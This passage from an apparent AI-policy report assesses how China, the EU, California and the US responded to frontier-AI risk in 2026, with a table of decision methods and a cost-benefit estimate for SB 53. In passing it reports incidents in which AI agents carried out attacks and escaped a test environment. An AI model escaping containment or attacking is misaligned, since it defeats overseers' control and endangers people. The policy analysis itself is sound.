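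That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (LessWrong, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

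The essay weakens the argument that caution elsewhere is pointless because China does not take the risk seriously. But neither the essay nor the announcement is law yet, and Chinese leaders also have commercial and military reasons to develop AI quickly. The standards will be more informative, especially if they cover models that companies use internally as well as products for the public.

### Which methods governments used

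Officials mostly relied on expert advice, historical comparison and negotiation. They rarely used the formal methods that economists and policy analysts have proposed.

| Method | What governments did |
| --- | --- |
| Cost-benefit analysis | The EU estimated the cost of its high-risk rules, but not the value of the harm they would prevent |
| Option value | California's report argued in words that the chance to act early would not last |
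| Speed limits | None in force, though California's SB 27 would create some |
| Robust decision making and adaptive pathways | No known use for these decisions |
| Triggers | The EU and California set thresholds in computing power. Companies mostly choose their own thresholds for dangerous abilities |
| Scheduled review | California will review its definitions every year |
| Building capacity | Britain and the United States set up testing bodies, and California will certify independent assessors |

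The decisions also rarely include an estimate of when the risks might materialise. SB 53's findings contain none, and Newsom gave none in his veto. This makes it hard to tell whether officials discounted a distant danger, thought it unlikely, or did not consider when it might occur.

Even a rough calculation would have been useful. If SB 53 cost companies $50 million a year, it would have to lower the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident, the law's minimum for a catastrophe, by five percentage points to break even. For a $5 trillion catastrophe, a reduction of 0.001 percentage points would be enough. The economic case for the law therefore depends mainly on disasters far larger than its minimum, which is a reason to collect evidence about those.

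There is little evidence yet on which policies work. Prabhakar and colleagues compare eight jurisdictions, but they assess the written policies, not whether companies comply or the public is safer.

### Deliberate choice or reaction to incidents

Governments paid much more attention to AI's risks in late 2026 than a year earlier. The timing suggests that they were reacting to the OpenAI attacks. Newsom's order and the White House Accord came within eleven days of each other, soon after the public learned about the attacks. California's officials cite such incidents as a reason for new rules. Newsom had rejected the argument for a shutdown mechanism in 2024 and changed his position only after the incidents. None of these governments had said in advance that an escape from a test environment would lead to stricter rules.

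The governor also wanted to draw a contrast with President Trump, a political opponent, and attacked him in the November announcement for leaving AI regulation to the companies.

But much of the content predated the incidents. Legislators introduced SB 813 and AB 1405 in early 2025, and an earlier version of SB 53 already included independent audits. By June 2025, the California report had recommended outside assessment and incident reporting. The EU had set the start date for its powers over general-purpose models two years in advance. Burnham's warning and California's proposed cap on AI that designs its successors concern a danger that has not yet occurred, which a purely reactive government would ignore.

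Forecasters also shortened their estimates in the same months as the incidents, largely because of METR's findings at Anthropic. A careful government might have changed its policy for that reason alone, and nobody can separate the influence of the forecasts from that of the headlines.

The timing of these decisions looks mostly reactive, though their content looks partly deliberate. Preparation affected what each government could do once it decided to act. The European Commission could consider formal investigations because it already had the power to conduct them, and California could draw on its earlier report and on nearly finished bills. The White House had repealed its main order on AI safety and had no law to replace it, so it had to ask the companies for promises.

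The governments were also lucky that the agents' attacks were serious enough to attract attention but, as far as anyone has reported, killed nobody.
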